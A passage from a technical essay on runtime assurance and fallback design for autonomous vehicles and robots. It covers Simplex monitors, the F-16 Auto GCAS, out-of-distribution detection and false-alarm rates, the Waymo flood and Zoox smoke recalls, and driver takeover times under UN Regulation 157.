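Later versions don't require engineers to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup's output during operation instead. In designs of this kind, the system always holds a complete plan for reaching a safe state. It accepts a new command only if it can find and check a plan for reaching a safe state after that command. Otherwise, it carries out the old plan.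 Mehmood and colleagues proved the method safe and used it to keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands.

Checking plans during operation takes computing time, which a small onboard computer may not have. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares conditions worked out in advance with verification of whole command sequences during operation. The conditions take very little computation to check, but they can be overcautious. Systems that verify whole sequences may run out of time and then have to fall back on a stored safe plan.

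### Runtime assurance in aviation

In the general approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, a monitor watches a controller while it operates and overrides it when necessary. The main controller can be a person, as it was in May 2016, when a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

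The F-16 system has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. It keeps predicting the path this manoeuvre would take, and starts the manoeuvre when that path would meet the terrain, allowing for a buffer.

The buffer can't be too large, because a system that intervenes early will interrupt pilots who are deliberately flying low. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. Engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery should start less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

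This concern also explains the order of the system's requirements, which were to do no harm, not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. The designers blocked automatic recoveries during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a supporting subsystem had failed, because they judged that a recovery in these conditions could be worse than none. An F-16 therefore sometimes flies without this backup, and the pilot has to know when.

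### Filters for learned controllers

Runtime assurance is attractive for controllers that use machine learning, because developers can retrain the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. But the switch to the backup can be abrupt. If the backup returns control as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may head straight for the edge of the safe region again, and the system keeps alternating between the two controllers. Auto GCAS avoids this alternation by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

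Another solution is a safety filter, which alters the command as little as possible. In one common form, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the commands u that keep the system recoverable,

where u_des is the command that the main controller wanted. If a learned driving policy asks for strong acceleration, the filter might allow gentle acceleration, and then none as the car nears the limit. The intervention is smoother than a switch, but the filter needs more computation and a mathematical description of the limit.

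*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, whose fallback ladder the previous section discussed, also reports recent results for a filter that rejects unsafe actions. Each version of the robot was tested in 600 simulated episodes. The robot collided in 18% of episodes with no filter and in 11% with a simple check for obstacles at the next step. A fuller check, which also required that the robot could still brake to a stop after each action, reduced collisions to 4% of episodes. The fuller check added other requirements too, such as stability and joint limits, so the improvement can't all be credited to the braking requirement.

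The filter also made the robot get stuck more often, in 17% of episodes compared with 12% without it. Adding a learned model to choose among the permitted actions reduced this to 9%, with collisions at 3%. A filter can only reject bad actions, so the robot still needs a good one to choose if it is to be useful.

For road vehicles, the harder problem is often seeing the obstacle at all. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design that pairs a learned driving system with a simple laser-based detector. The detector doesn't classify objects. Its designers can prove that it will find an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

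y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. So a low object has to be closer before detection is certain, and the guaranteed detection distance sets a maximum safe speed. With made-up values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find an object 1.2 metres high at 100 metres, but an object half a metre high only at 30 metres. By the stopping formula, the car could travel at 26.4 metres per second if it had to stop only for the taller object, and at just 13.6 if it had to stop for both. Somebody has to decide how small an obstacle the car may fail to stop for.

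### How long the switch takes

The delay t in the stopping formula has to include the time needed to change controllers. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) measured that time for a car that can use a nearby server, reached over a 5G network, to plan its path for the next few seconds. The fallback is to resume planning on the car's own computer.

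In 500 simulated runs, an object appeared in front of a car. In 99% of cases the car responded within 0.319 seconds when planning on board, and within 0.450 seconds when using the server. At 30 metres per second, a car travels almost 4 metres in the extra time.

Switching back to the onboard planner took an average of 95.76 milliseconds when the planner was inactive and 53.69 milliseconds when it was already running at a low update rate. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 2.9 metres during the first delay and 1.6 metres during the second. For the motorway car with 100 metres of clear road, an extra 96 milliseconds would lower the maximum speed only slightly, from about 26.4 to 26.0 metres per second, but designers need to allow for it.

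Dehler and colleagues use the measurements to decide when the car should prepare. Their rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical definition of safe distances between vehicles. The car enters a "guarded" state and warms up its own planner when the gap to another vehicle is too small to wait for the server to respond, but still large enough for the car to switch to onboard control and then respond. If the gap becomes too small even for that, the car switches to onboard control and brakes or steers away.

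In eight drives on real roads, the car entered the guarded state and returned to safe seven times without needing to switch. Six other times, it prepared in the guarded state before a switch. Four times it went straight from safe to dangerous, with no chance to prepare.

Those four cases aren't surprising. The stopping formula gives a guarded zone only about 2.3 metres deep for a car approaching a stationary object at 30 metres per second, and the car would cross it in less than a tenth of a second. Preparation works well when the gap closes slowly, but the design must also be safe when the car has no time to prepare.

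The published switching times are averages from a few dozen trials, whereas the response times are values the system met 99% of the time. A safety calculation needs the slow cases for both. Dehler and colleagues argue that 99% is enough because a planner running ten times a second would be late only about once every ten seconds, and the next cycle would probably be on time. This assumes that slow cycles occur separately, but heavy traffic, when a late response would matter most, could slow many in a row.

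### The stop that is "always available"

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* assumes that the safe stop at the start of its fallback ladder is always available. The design keeps it available by checking, before each action, that the robot will still be able to brake safely afterwards. The robot refuses any action that fails this check, just as the motorway car keeps its stop by staying below 26.4 metres per second.

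The assumption is therefore only as good as the information behind the check. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* acknowledges three ways it can fail: a depth sensor may miss a transparent obstacle, a payload may change the stopping distance, or a person may move into the robot's path after the check. The last is especially difficult because someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost a metre in 0.6 seconds. A robot that needs that long to stop has to keep an extra metre away from anywhere a person might appear, so it might hardly move in a busy corridor.

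In simulation, the robot collided in about 24 of 600 episodes (4%) when it used the full set of checks but no learned model. A stop that was always available and always safe should have prevented collisions with anything the robot had modelled correctly, so presumably the checks missed something. There were no tests on a physical robot.

### When several assumptions fail together

A proof that a system can always recover applies to the disturbances in W and to a model of how the machine behaves. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can widen W to include a worn tyre or a moderate gust and prove the result again, but they can't do this for a situation they haven't thought of.

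An unforeseen situation can also defeat several protections at once. Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 26 metres per second with 100 metres of clear road. It needs 97.5 metres to stop, so it is just inside its recoverable region. Violent hail then reduces its achievable braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared and its sensor range to 60 metres. The car now needs about 126 metres to stop, more than twice its sensor range. If the decision module still uses the old braking figure, it will underestimate the stopping distance. The backup's plan of stopping in the lane has also become more dangerous, because drivers behind can't see well either.

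If the model, the sensors and the backup each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given journey, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together on one journey in a billion. But if the same hailstorm defeats all three, they will fail together as often as a journey meets such a storm. Designers who multiply the separate probabilities will greatly overestimate the system's safety.

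Bansal and colleagues prove a version of this point for software. In the earlier design, the laser-based detector protects the car even if the learned obstacle detector fails. That guarantee no longer holds if both detectors rely on the same earlier processing stage, because a fault there can disable both. They therefore forbid the safety layer from using anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on.

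They do allow it to use the learned system's lane detection, so that the car doesn't brake fully for an obstacle in the next lane. They count lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither feeds into the other. Under this definition, the two can still share a source. In their tests, a single learned model produced both from the same camera and laser data, so glare or spray could easily cause errors in both.

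Their formulas show how much risk this could add. As an invented example, suppose that both detectors are wrong, that a lane fault has a 10% chance of directly causing an unsafe action, and that an obstacle fault has a 50% chance if nothing stops it. The risk would be 55% with no safety layer and 10% with the earlier design. With the new design, it would be 32.5% if the lane fault also had a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept what they consider a small loss of robustness in return for less unnecessary braking, and note that neither design guarantees safety when both detectors fail. Whether the loss is small depends on how often the detectors fail together, which is most likely in an unfamiliar scene.

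The proof also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. The main tests took place in a simulator, in clear daylight on a good road. The simulated laser scanner took two measurements a second. At 30 metres per second, a car would cover 15 metres between measurements, as much as the whole reaction allowance in the worked example.

### What extra protection costs

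Designers can respond by widening the margins. If the motorway car keeps 20 of its 100 clear metres in reserve, its maximum speed falls from about 26.4 to 23.4 metres per second, and a 100-kilometre journey with that visibility throughout takes about eight minutes longer. The reserve helps against many causes that nobody listed, including a worn tyre, a slow computer and a sensor that overestimates the clear distance. But it wouldn't have been enough in the hailstorm, and a margin large enough for every imaginable storm would prevent the car from driving at all.

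Independent sensing reduces the chance that one cause will blind both the main controller and the backup. To be worth the money, the second sensor should fail under different conditions from the first, and its data should follow a separate path to the safety layer. But a simple, independent detector lacks context. For example, the earlier version of Bansal and colleagues' system treated every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's lane. Unless designers control such false alarms, the extra sensor can create a new danger.

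A simpler backup is easier to verify and contains fewer hidden mistakes. The F-16's backup uses a single recovery manoeuvre, which pilots also recognise from their own training. But a backup with one response can recover from fewer states. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft can choose from nine manoeuvres, so it can recover from more situations, but engineers have more to check. In a car, the simplest backup only brakes in its lane. To reach the hard shoulder, a backup needs much of the perception and steering that made the main controller hard to trust.

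Slowing down early is the most general of these precautions, because it helps whether the problem turns out to be grip, visibility or reaction time. Going from 30 to 20 metres per second cuts the motorway car's stopping distance from 127.5 to 60 metres. But unless the car drives slowly all the time, it has to detect that something is unfamiliar before it can respond by slowing down.

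## Noticing that the situation is outside the design

A fallback protects people only once something triggers it. It can become necessary because a component has broken, because the car has reached a known limit of its operating domain, such as fog, or because it has met a situation that nobody considered during design. Each problem needs its own means of detection, and unconsidered situations are by far the hardest to detect.

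### Twenty-seven reasons to stop

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected 27 reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. They drew on outside sources and their own experience, and don't claim the list is complete. Seventeen are driving failures inside the operating domain, four arise at its limits, and six are "unexpected, unconsidered by design".

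These groups don't quite match the three problems. The seventeen driving failures include faulty hardware, software errors and loss of power, but also lost radio connections, passengers interfering with the controls, and nine changes in the surroundings, such as fog banks, flash ice and flooding. Unreliable sensor information is listed under the limits of the domain, although a broken sensor could cause it. A designer deciding which detectors to build therefore has to sort the list again.

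| Problem | Examples from the list | How a system can detect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | Hardware fault, software error, power failure | Self-checks, cross-checks between sensors | Working equipment that misreads the scene |
| Known limit of the operating domain | Heavy rain, fog, poor road markings | Monitors of weather, road type and map validity | Local or sudden changes, and anything without a monitor |
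| Situation outside the design | Hazards worse than the assumed values, combinations nobody imagined | Out-of-distribution detection, uncertainty estimates, classifiers that can decline to answer | Novelty that resembles something familiar |

Only one of the six "unconsidered" reasons covers situations beyond imagination, and it also includes those that designers excluded as extremely improbable. The others include foreseeable hazards that designers overlooked, hazards that exceed the values they assumed, and conditions that have changed since the last update. Kröger and Brettin describe the group as things nobody could reasonably have anticipated, yet they call some of the entries foreseeable. Engineers can reduce the foreseeable part by analysing more hazards and studying reports from the road, so they need a general novelty detector only for the rest.

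Flooding, which is on the list, and smoke, which isn't, both led to recalls in 2026, so knowing about a hazard is not enough to make a car respond to it. Roadworks are on the list too, yet California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways in November 2026 over repeated incursions into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

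The regulations have a similar gap. Kröger and Brettin combine EU, German and Swiss rules into one definition, under which an automated driving system must recognise technical malfunctions and the limits of its domain, and must handle reasonably foreseeable traffic. The definition doesn't require the system to recognise a situation nobody foresaw. The rules also call for a minimal risk manoeuvre when the car is "stuck". This is a useful catch-all because software can detect that a car is making no progress without knowing why, but by then the car may already be standing in water.

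### Checking the equipment and the conditions

Component faults are the easiest to detect. In a self-check, a part tests itself or another part tests it, which can reveal a missed computer deadline, a voltage outside its permitted range or a corrupted message. A cross-check compares measurements that ought to agree. If the wheels are turning at a rate that implies 30 metres per second while satellite positioning gives 24, one of the measurements is wrong or the wheels are slipping. A third source can settle a disagreement by vote, but the vote goes wrong if two sources fail in the same way, as the angle-of-attack sensors did on the Lufthansa A321.

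All of these checks test the equipment. When every sensor is working and detects a smooth, flat surface ahead, the cross-check passes, even if that surface is still water half a metre deep.

To detect a known limit, engineers need a measurement and a threshold. For weather, the car can use its own rain sensor, and the operator can add forecasts and official alerts. For road type, the car can look up its position on a map. To check that the map is still valid, it can compare the lane markings it sees with the stored ones and reject the map where they differ by too much. The measurement is usually the weak point. For example, a weather alert may arrive an hour late and cover a whole county when the water is collecting under one bridge.

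*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that a system should monitor whether the argument for its safety still holds. In the hailstorm example, the car's stopping distance relied on braking of 4 metres per second squared. Each time it brakes, the car could compare that figure with its actual deceleration, and drive more slowly if the road allows only 3.

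### Classifiers that can decline to answer

Neither kind of check helps with an object that is new to the software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) points out that an ordinary image classifier divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed set of labels, so it cannot report that the right label is missing. If the labels are "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "empty road", the classifier has to assign a loose tarpaulin to one of the three.

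Researchers call an input "out of distribution" when it doesn't come from the same range of data as the training examples. The usual baseline for detecting such inputs, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in the 2010s, needs no new equipment. It takes the probability p of the classifier's top label as a measure of familiarity. A classifier with permission to decline then follows a simple rule:

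give the top label if p ≥ τ; otherwise, decline to answer.

The threshold τ should depend on what each outcome costs. If a wrong answer costs W and declining costs D, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so declining is better when (1 − p)W > D. The threshold is therefore

τ = 1 − D/W.

If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as declining, the classifier should decline whenever p, the probability that its answer is right, is below 0.98. If a wrong answer is only 10 times as bad, perhaps because declining makes the car stop in a motorway lane, the threshold falls to 0.90 and the car acts on less certain answers. A gentler fallback allows the car to decline more often, so engineers must choose the fallback before they set the threshold.

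The formula also assumes that p is accurate, meaning that the classifier is right 98% of the time when it reports 0.98. Developers can check this only on the kinds of objects they have collected images of, and the classifier may give the tarpaulin a 0.99 probability of being empty road.

Developers can also base the score on disagreement among several separately trained networks, or on how far an image lies from the training examples in the network's internal features. Another option is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar data and tends to rebuild unfamiliar data badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a monitor for an autonomous ship that predicts the vessel's next state, then uses an autoencoder to assess whether that state would be out of distribution. Checking the predicted state gives a little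 extra warning time.

Whatever the score, someone has to choose a cut-off. If it is too strict, the system misses real novelty, and if it is too sensitive, it raises alarms about ordinary scenes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error rather than for cars, measures this trade-off in a common way. It sets the alarm threshold as high as possible while still catching at least 95% of abnormal moments, then counts the share of normal moments that also exceed it. A detector that has learned nothing gets about 0.95, since it flags normal and abnormal moments equally often. For eight of the nine kinds of anomaly tested, the detector that was best overall at ranking abnormal moments above normal ones also had the fewest false alarms at this setting. It didn't for the ninth, so it is worth comparing detectors at the threshold they will use.

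A false-positive rate that seems good on a benchmark can be far too high on the road. The motorway car covers 1,000 kilometres in a little over nine hours. If it checks ten images a second, it checks about 333,000 over that distance. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To have only one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres, it would need a rate of about 0.0003%.

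So the car needs time to combine evidence from many images before it acts. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares where the software predicted other road users would go with where they went, to detect when the errors switch to a worse pattern. The aim is to detect this change as quickly as possible while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen value, γ. Raising γ makes detection slower.

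How much slower depends on how distinct the abnormal errors are. In the simplest textbook version of the problem, with independent observations and a large γ, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / K observations,

where K measures how strongly each observation distinguishes an abnormal pattern from a normal one. With an invented K of 0.5 and one false alarm allowed per 333,000 observations, the delay is about 25 observations, or 2.5 seconds at ten a second. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 76 metres in that time. If it had only 100 metres of clear road, it would hit the object. A monitor of this kind is better suited to conditions that develop gradually, and it wouldn't react to a stationary object unless the traffic around it began to behave oddly.

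### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a car meets one situation outside its design every 10,000 kilometres, that its detector catches 95% of them, and that it gives one false alarm every 1,000 kilometres. Over 10,000 kilometres it will produce an average of 0.95 real alarms and 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%.

A detector can catch 95% of real events and still give ten false alarms for every real one, because the events are so rare. Making it more sensitive would hardly change that ratio.

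| Real events detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 per 1,000 km | 9% |
| 100% | 1 per 1,000 km | 9% |
| 95% | 1 per 10,000 km | 49% |
| 80% | 1 per 10,000 km | 44% |
| 95% | 1 per 100,000 km | 90% |

If 100 such cars each drive 200 kilometres a day and stop in their lane at every alarm, they will make about 20 needless stops a day and two useful ones. They will also miss one real event every ten days. For this policy to reduce harm overall, an average useful stop has to prevent more than ten times the harm that an average needless stop causes. That may be true on a quiet street at 5 metres per second, but it is much less likely on a motorway.

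Needless braking already hurts people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a TechCrunch investigation of US workplace-injury data found dozens of injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. The data are incomplete because the reporting rules are narrow.

Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore the system. A remote operator who dismissed every alarm from these cars without looking would be right 91% of the time. The F-16 pilot expected much less tolerance from other pilots, and thought that one false recovery would lead them to switch off Auto GCAS.

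Designers can reduce the trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm could make the car slow down, which delays it by a few seconds, and the car would stop only if a second check confirmed the alarm. If that check confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the car would make 0.855 useful stops and 0.5 needless ones per 10,000 kilometres, so 63% of its stops would be justified. But it would fail to stop for over 14% of real events, up from 5%. These figures also depend on the two checks failing independently.

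### Waymo and the flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's defect notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Next Web reported that the flood swept the car into a creek.

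According to the form, a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water on a faster road, so the defect was not a failure to perceive the hazard. Because Waymo left the box for the cause blank, the public record doesn't explain why the car might not stop. Waymo may have required stronger evidence on faster roads, where a needless stop is more dangerous, or the software may have treated slowing as a sufficient response to standing water.

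*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should gain more autonomy only when its developers have tied each safety property to a measurable signal, a predefined action and a person responsible for escalation. Waymo's car had the signal, but its predefined action was inadequate.

Waymo's interim remedy, applied to all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, left that action unchanged and used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This made flooding a limit of the operating domain while Waymo worked on a permanent fix. The remedy was quick and avoided having to recognise deep water, but it relied on the company knowing where and when floods were likely.

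In May, a sudden storm hit Atlanta and Waymo's cars drove into water again. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. The Next Web concluded that the weather monitor had no signal to act on. But Waymo said official alerts were only one of its inputs, so the others presumably gave too little warning as well. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather monitor could predict, and the company didn't answer.

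One of the newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo that got stuck three times that day. The first time, it pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, so the fallback itself took the car into the water. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The third time, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the next lane.

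A Waymo made the opposite error in Austin that month. Witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* said it blocked a road that had water across it, while human drivers in the next lane passed without trouble. If Waymo only made its cars more reluctant to enter water, it would see more cases like Austin's and fewer like the one during the April flood in San Antonio. To reduce both, the cars need a better estimate of the water's depth.

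*Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) reported that Waymo made its weather alerts react faster and updated its floodwater-detection software before returning to the city in September. That year San Francisco had its wettest 18 November since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, the city's mayor said in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before staff remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking traffic. The reports don't establish how many cars had refused to enter the water and how many had stalled in it.

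When more storms were forecast for the following week, Waymo stopped its service at 4 a.m. that Monday, before the rain arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is the most dependable response to a known limit, because no car has to recognise that it has reached the limit. But nobody can get a ride, even on streets that stay dry.

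### Zoox and the smoke

On 20 June 2026, a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also empty, met heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where crews were working. There were no cones around the scene. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out, and the first responders put cones across two of the three lanes.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. No fallback began on the approach because, as far as the record shows, nothing had registered the smoke as a reason for one. The car reacted only once it was inside the scene. Zoox doesn't state in the form what the car reacted to, and it left the cause blank.

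Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released new software to its 105 cars on 15 July. It's unclear whether the cars could already detect and respond to heavy smoke. In the recall form, Zoox writes that the update enhances an existing ability to do so. In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Quartz (2026), it said that the update adds this ability to the cars' existing ability to detect emergency scenes. The difference matters for judging the fallback. If the cars could already detect and respond to smoke, the threshold or training was inadequate, but if they couldn't, the designers had left out a foreseeable hazard.

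Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, and nobody was hurt. However, driverless cars entering emergency scenes were already a familiar problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the week before the recall announcement, the head of NHTSA had warned the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

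Both companies responded by adding the missed hazard to what their systems look for or avoid. That should help with future floods and fires, but it won't help with hazards the companies still haven't added.

### Can a system detect novelty in general?

Ideally, a detector would learn what normal driving looks like and flag everything else, so nobody would have to name floods or smoke in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* takes this approach. Its main method learns only from familiar data, assumes nothing about the unfamiliar data, and outperformed the techniques of its time on standard image collections.

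*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular methods can't do this job because they measure something other than novelty. Methods based on uncertainty measure how hard it is to choose a label. A cyclist half hidden by a van is hard to label but quite ordinary, while a tarpaulin may look so much like tarmac that the classifier labels it as road with high confidence. Methods based on internal features measure distance from the training data, but they rely on the features that helped the network with its training task. A network trained to tell vehicles from pedestrians may have discarded whatever distinguishes a wet road from a deep flood. The two roads then have the same features, and no threshold can separate them.

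Li and colleagues find that these errors persist despite the standard improvements, which include larger models, more data, combinations of scores, better estimates of what a model doesn't know, and training on examples of strange inputs. The 2021 work found that training on arbitrary outside images made detection more reliable. Both findings can be true because such training can help with novelty that resembles those images and still leave the detector measuring the wrong thing.

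An alternative is to estimate directly how common each kind of input is and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues find fundamental limits here too. One difficulty is that rarity depends on how engineers describe the data. Suppose a car's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 metres per second, so no speed is rarer than another. The same driving can also be described by braking distance, v²/(2a), where a is a constant deceleration. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the high-speed cases are spread over a wider range, and a case at 30 metres per second is ten times as rare, per metre of braking distance, as one at 3. A detector that flags rare values would therefore flag fast driving if it used braking distance, but nothing if it used speed.

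This supports the view that a situation is only ever novel in some respect, and that somebody has to choose which respects count. Defenders of general detection can reply that a car needs to notice only the novelty that makes it dangerous to keep driving, and not, for example, a billboard in an unknown language. The list of features for that can be fairly short. The delivery van's monitor counted laser points inside a safe zone without identifying the object. A car could similarly monitor how far it can see, how well its tyres grip and whether other road users move as predicted, all of which its fallback depends on.

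Such a list is still an assumption, but it covers many causes that nobody named. A visibility check would probably have detected the smoke that Zoox's car drove into, even if the software had no category for smoke. Deep water is harder to detect, because a car can't measure its loss of grip until it is already in the flood.

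## Handing control to a person

When a car detects that it can't continue, the simplest fallback to build is to ask the person in the driving seat to take over. The manufacturer doesn't need to supply a second controller, and a person may recognise at a glance an object that the software couldn't classify, such as a tarpaulin. But a handover takes time, and the system has to control the hazard until the person is ready.

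### From the alert to stable driving

Suppose the driver of the motorway car is reading when the car issues a takeover request. The driver then has to complete five stages.

| Stage | What the driver has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice the request | The driver is asleep, or takes the sound for a phone |
| Attention | Stop reading and look at the road | The driver looks at the dashboard message instead |
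| Understanding | Work out what is ahead and what the surrounding traffic is doing | The driver sees the object but misses the lorry in the next lane |
| Physical control | Hold the wheel, reach the pedals, and steer or brake | The seat is too far back, or the driver has a laptop on their knees |
| Stable performance | Keep the car at a suitable speed and position | The driver steers too hard, then overcorrects |

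The stages don't always happen in this order. People grab the wheel by reflex, so a driver may have physical control before they understand the situation. A simple sensor can detect hands on the wheel, but not whether the driver understands what is happening. In the eleven Autopilot crashes with detailed data, all the drivers were holding the wheel, so such a sensor would have detected no problem.

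Researchers measure the speed and quality of a takeover separately. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues describe an experiment on a four-lane rural highway in which drivers had to steer around an unexpected obstacle in their lane. The takeover time ended when the driver pressed two buttons on the steering wheel. Quality depended on how far the car then moved sideways. A shift of less than 3.5 metres was low quality, because the car was still in the blocked lane. A shift of 3.5 to 7 metres was high quality, and 7 to 10 metres was medium, because the driver had avoided the obstacle but swerved too far. A driver who pressed the buttons after two seconds but stayed in the blocked lane would have an excellent takeover time and still crash.

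### How long drivers take

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a simulator experiment with 26 drivers who had no reason to hurry. When the drivers were only monitoring the car, they took a median of about 4.6 seconds to resume control, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. When they were reading, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds, with a range of about 3 to 21.

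People take over faster when the situation is urgent. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, many of them involving an imminent hazard, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Even in their first laboratory trial, drivers probably perform better than they would on the road, because they expect something to happen, while someone who buys an automated car may use it for months before the first urgent request.

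Drivers who respond quickly can still drive poorly. Christian Gold and colleagues reported in 2013 that drivers who had 5 seconds before reaching an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers who had 7, but generally drove worse afterwards. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control. A designer who stops measuring when the driver touches the wheel will miss most of that period.

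The median is the wrong figure for a designer to use, because half of all drivers are slower. If the system needs to work for 99 drivers in 100, an experiment with 26 people is too small to establish how much time to allow.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane and let the driver do something else. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

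When such a system needs the driver, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds, and it suspends any entertainment on the car's own screens. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request started before beginning the manoeuvre, but can begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer, even before the 10 seconds are over.

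Under the regulation, if a driver answers the request by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch itself off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking.

Ten seconds is longer than most takeovers in the experiments but shorter than the slowest ones. At the 60 km/h limit in the first version of the regulation, a car covers 167 metres in that time. In 2022, regulators adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

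Suppose the motorway car now has 250 metres of clear road ahead instead of 100. If it keeps its speed while the driver takes over, the takeover time joins the delay in the stopping-distance formula. With a 10-second takeover, a further delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time only if

10.5v + v²/8 ≤ 250,

which gives a maximum speed of about 19 metres per second (70 km/h). At 30 metres per second, the car would reach the object after 8.3 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds had run out.

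| Takeover time | Distance needed from 30 m/s | Highest speed with 250 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 217.5 m | 32.9 m/s |
| 5 s | 277.5 m | 27.8 m/s |
| 7 s | 337.5 m | 23.9 m/s |
| 10 s | 427.5 m | 19.3 m/s |
| 20 s | 727.5 m | 11.4 m/s |

A car that brakes by itself needs only 127.5 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. It could therefore wait about four seconds for the driver before it had to brake. More than half of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than that, even when they weren't reading. So to travel faster than 19 metres per second with this view of the road, the car needs a fallback that works without the driver.

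The car can slow down while it waits for the driver, though. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared for the ten seconds, it slows from 30 to 10 metres per second and covers 200 metres. Including half a second before the car starts braking and another half-second before the driver does, the whole stop takes 232.5 metres. The handover then fits into the available road, but only because the car does most of the slowing before the driver takes over.

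### Air France 447

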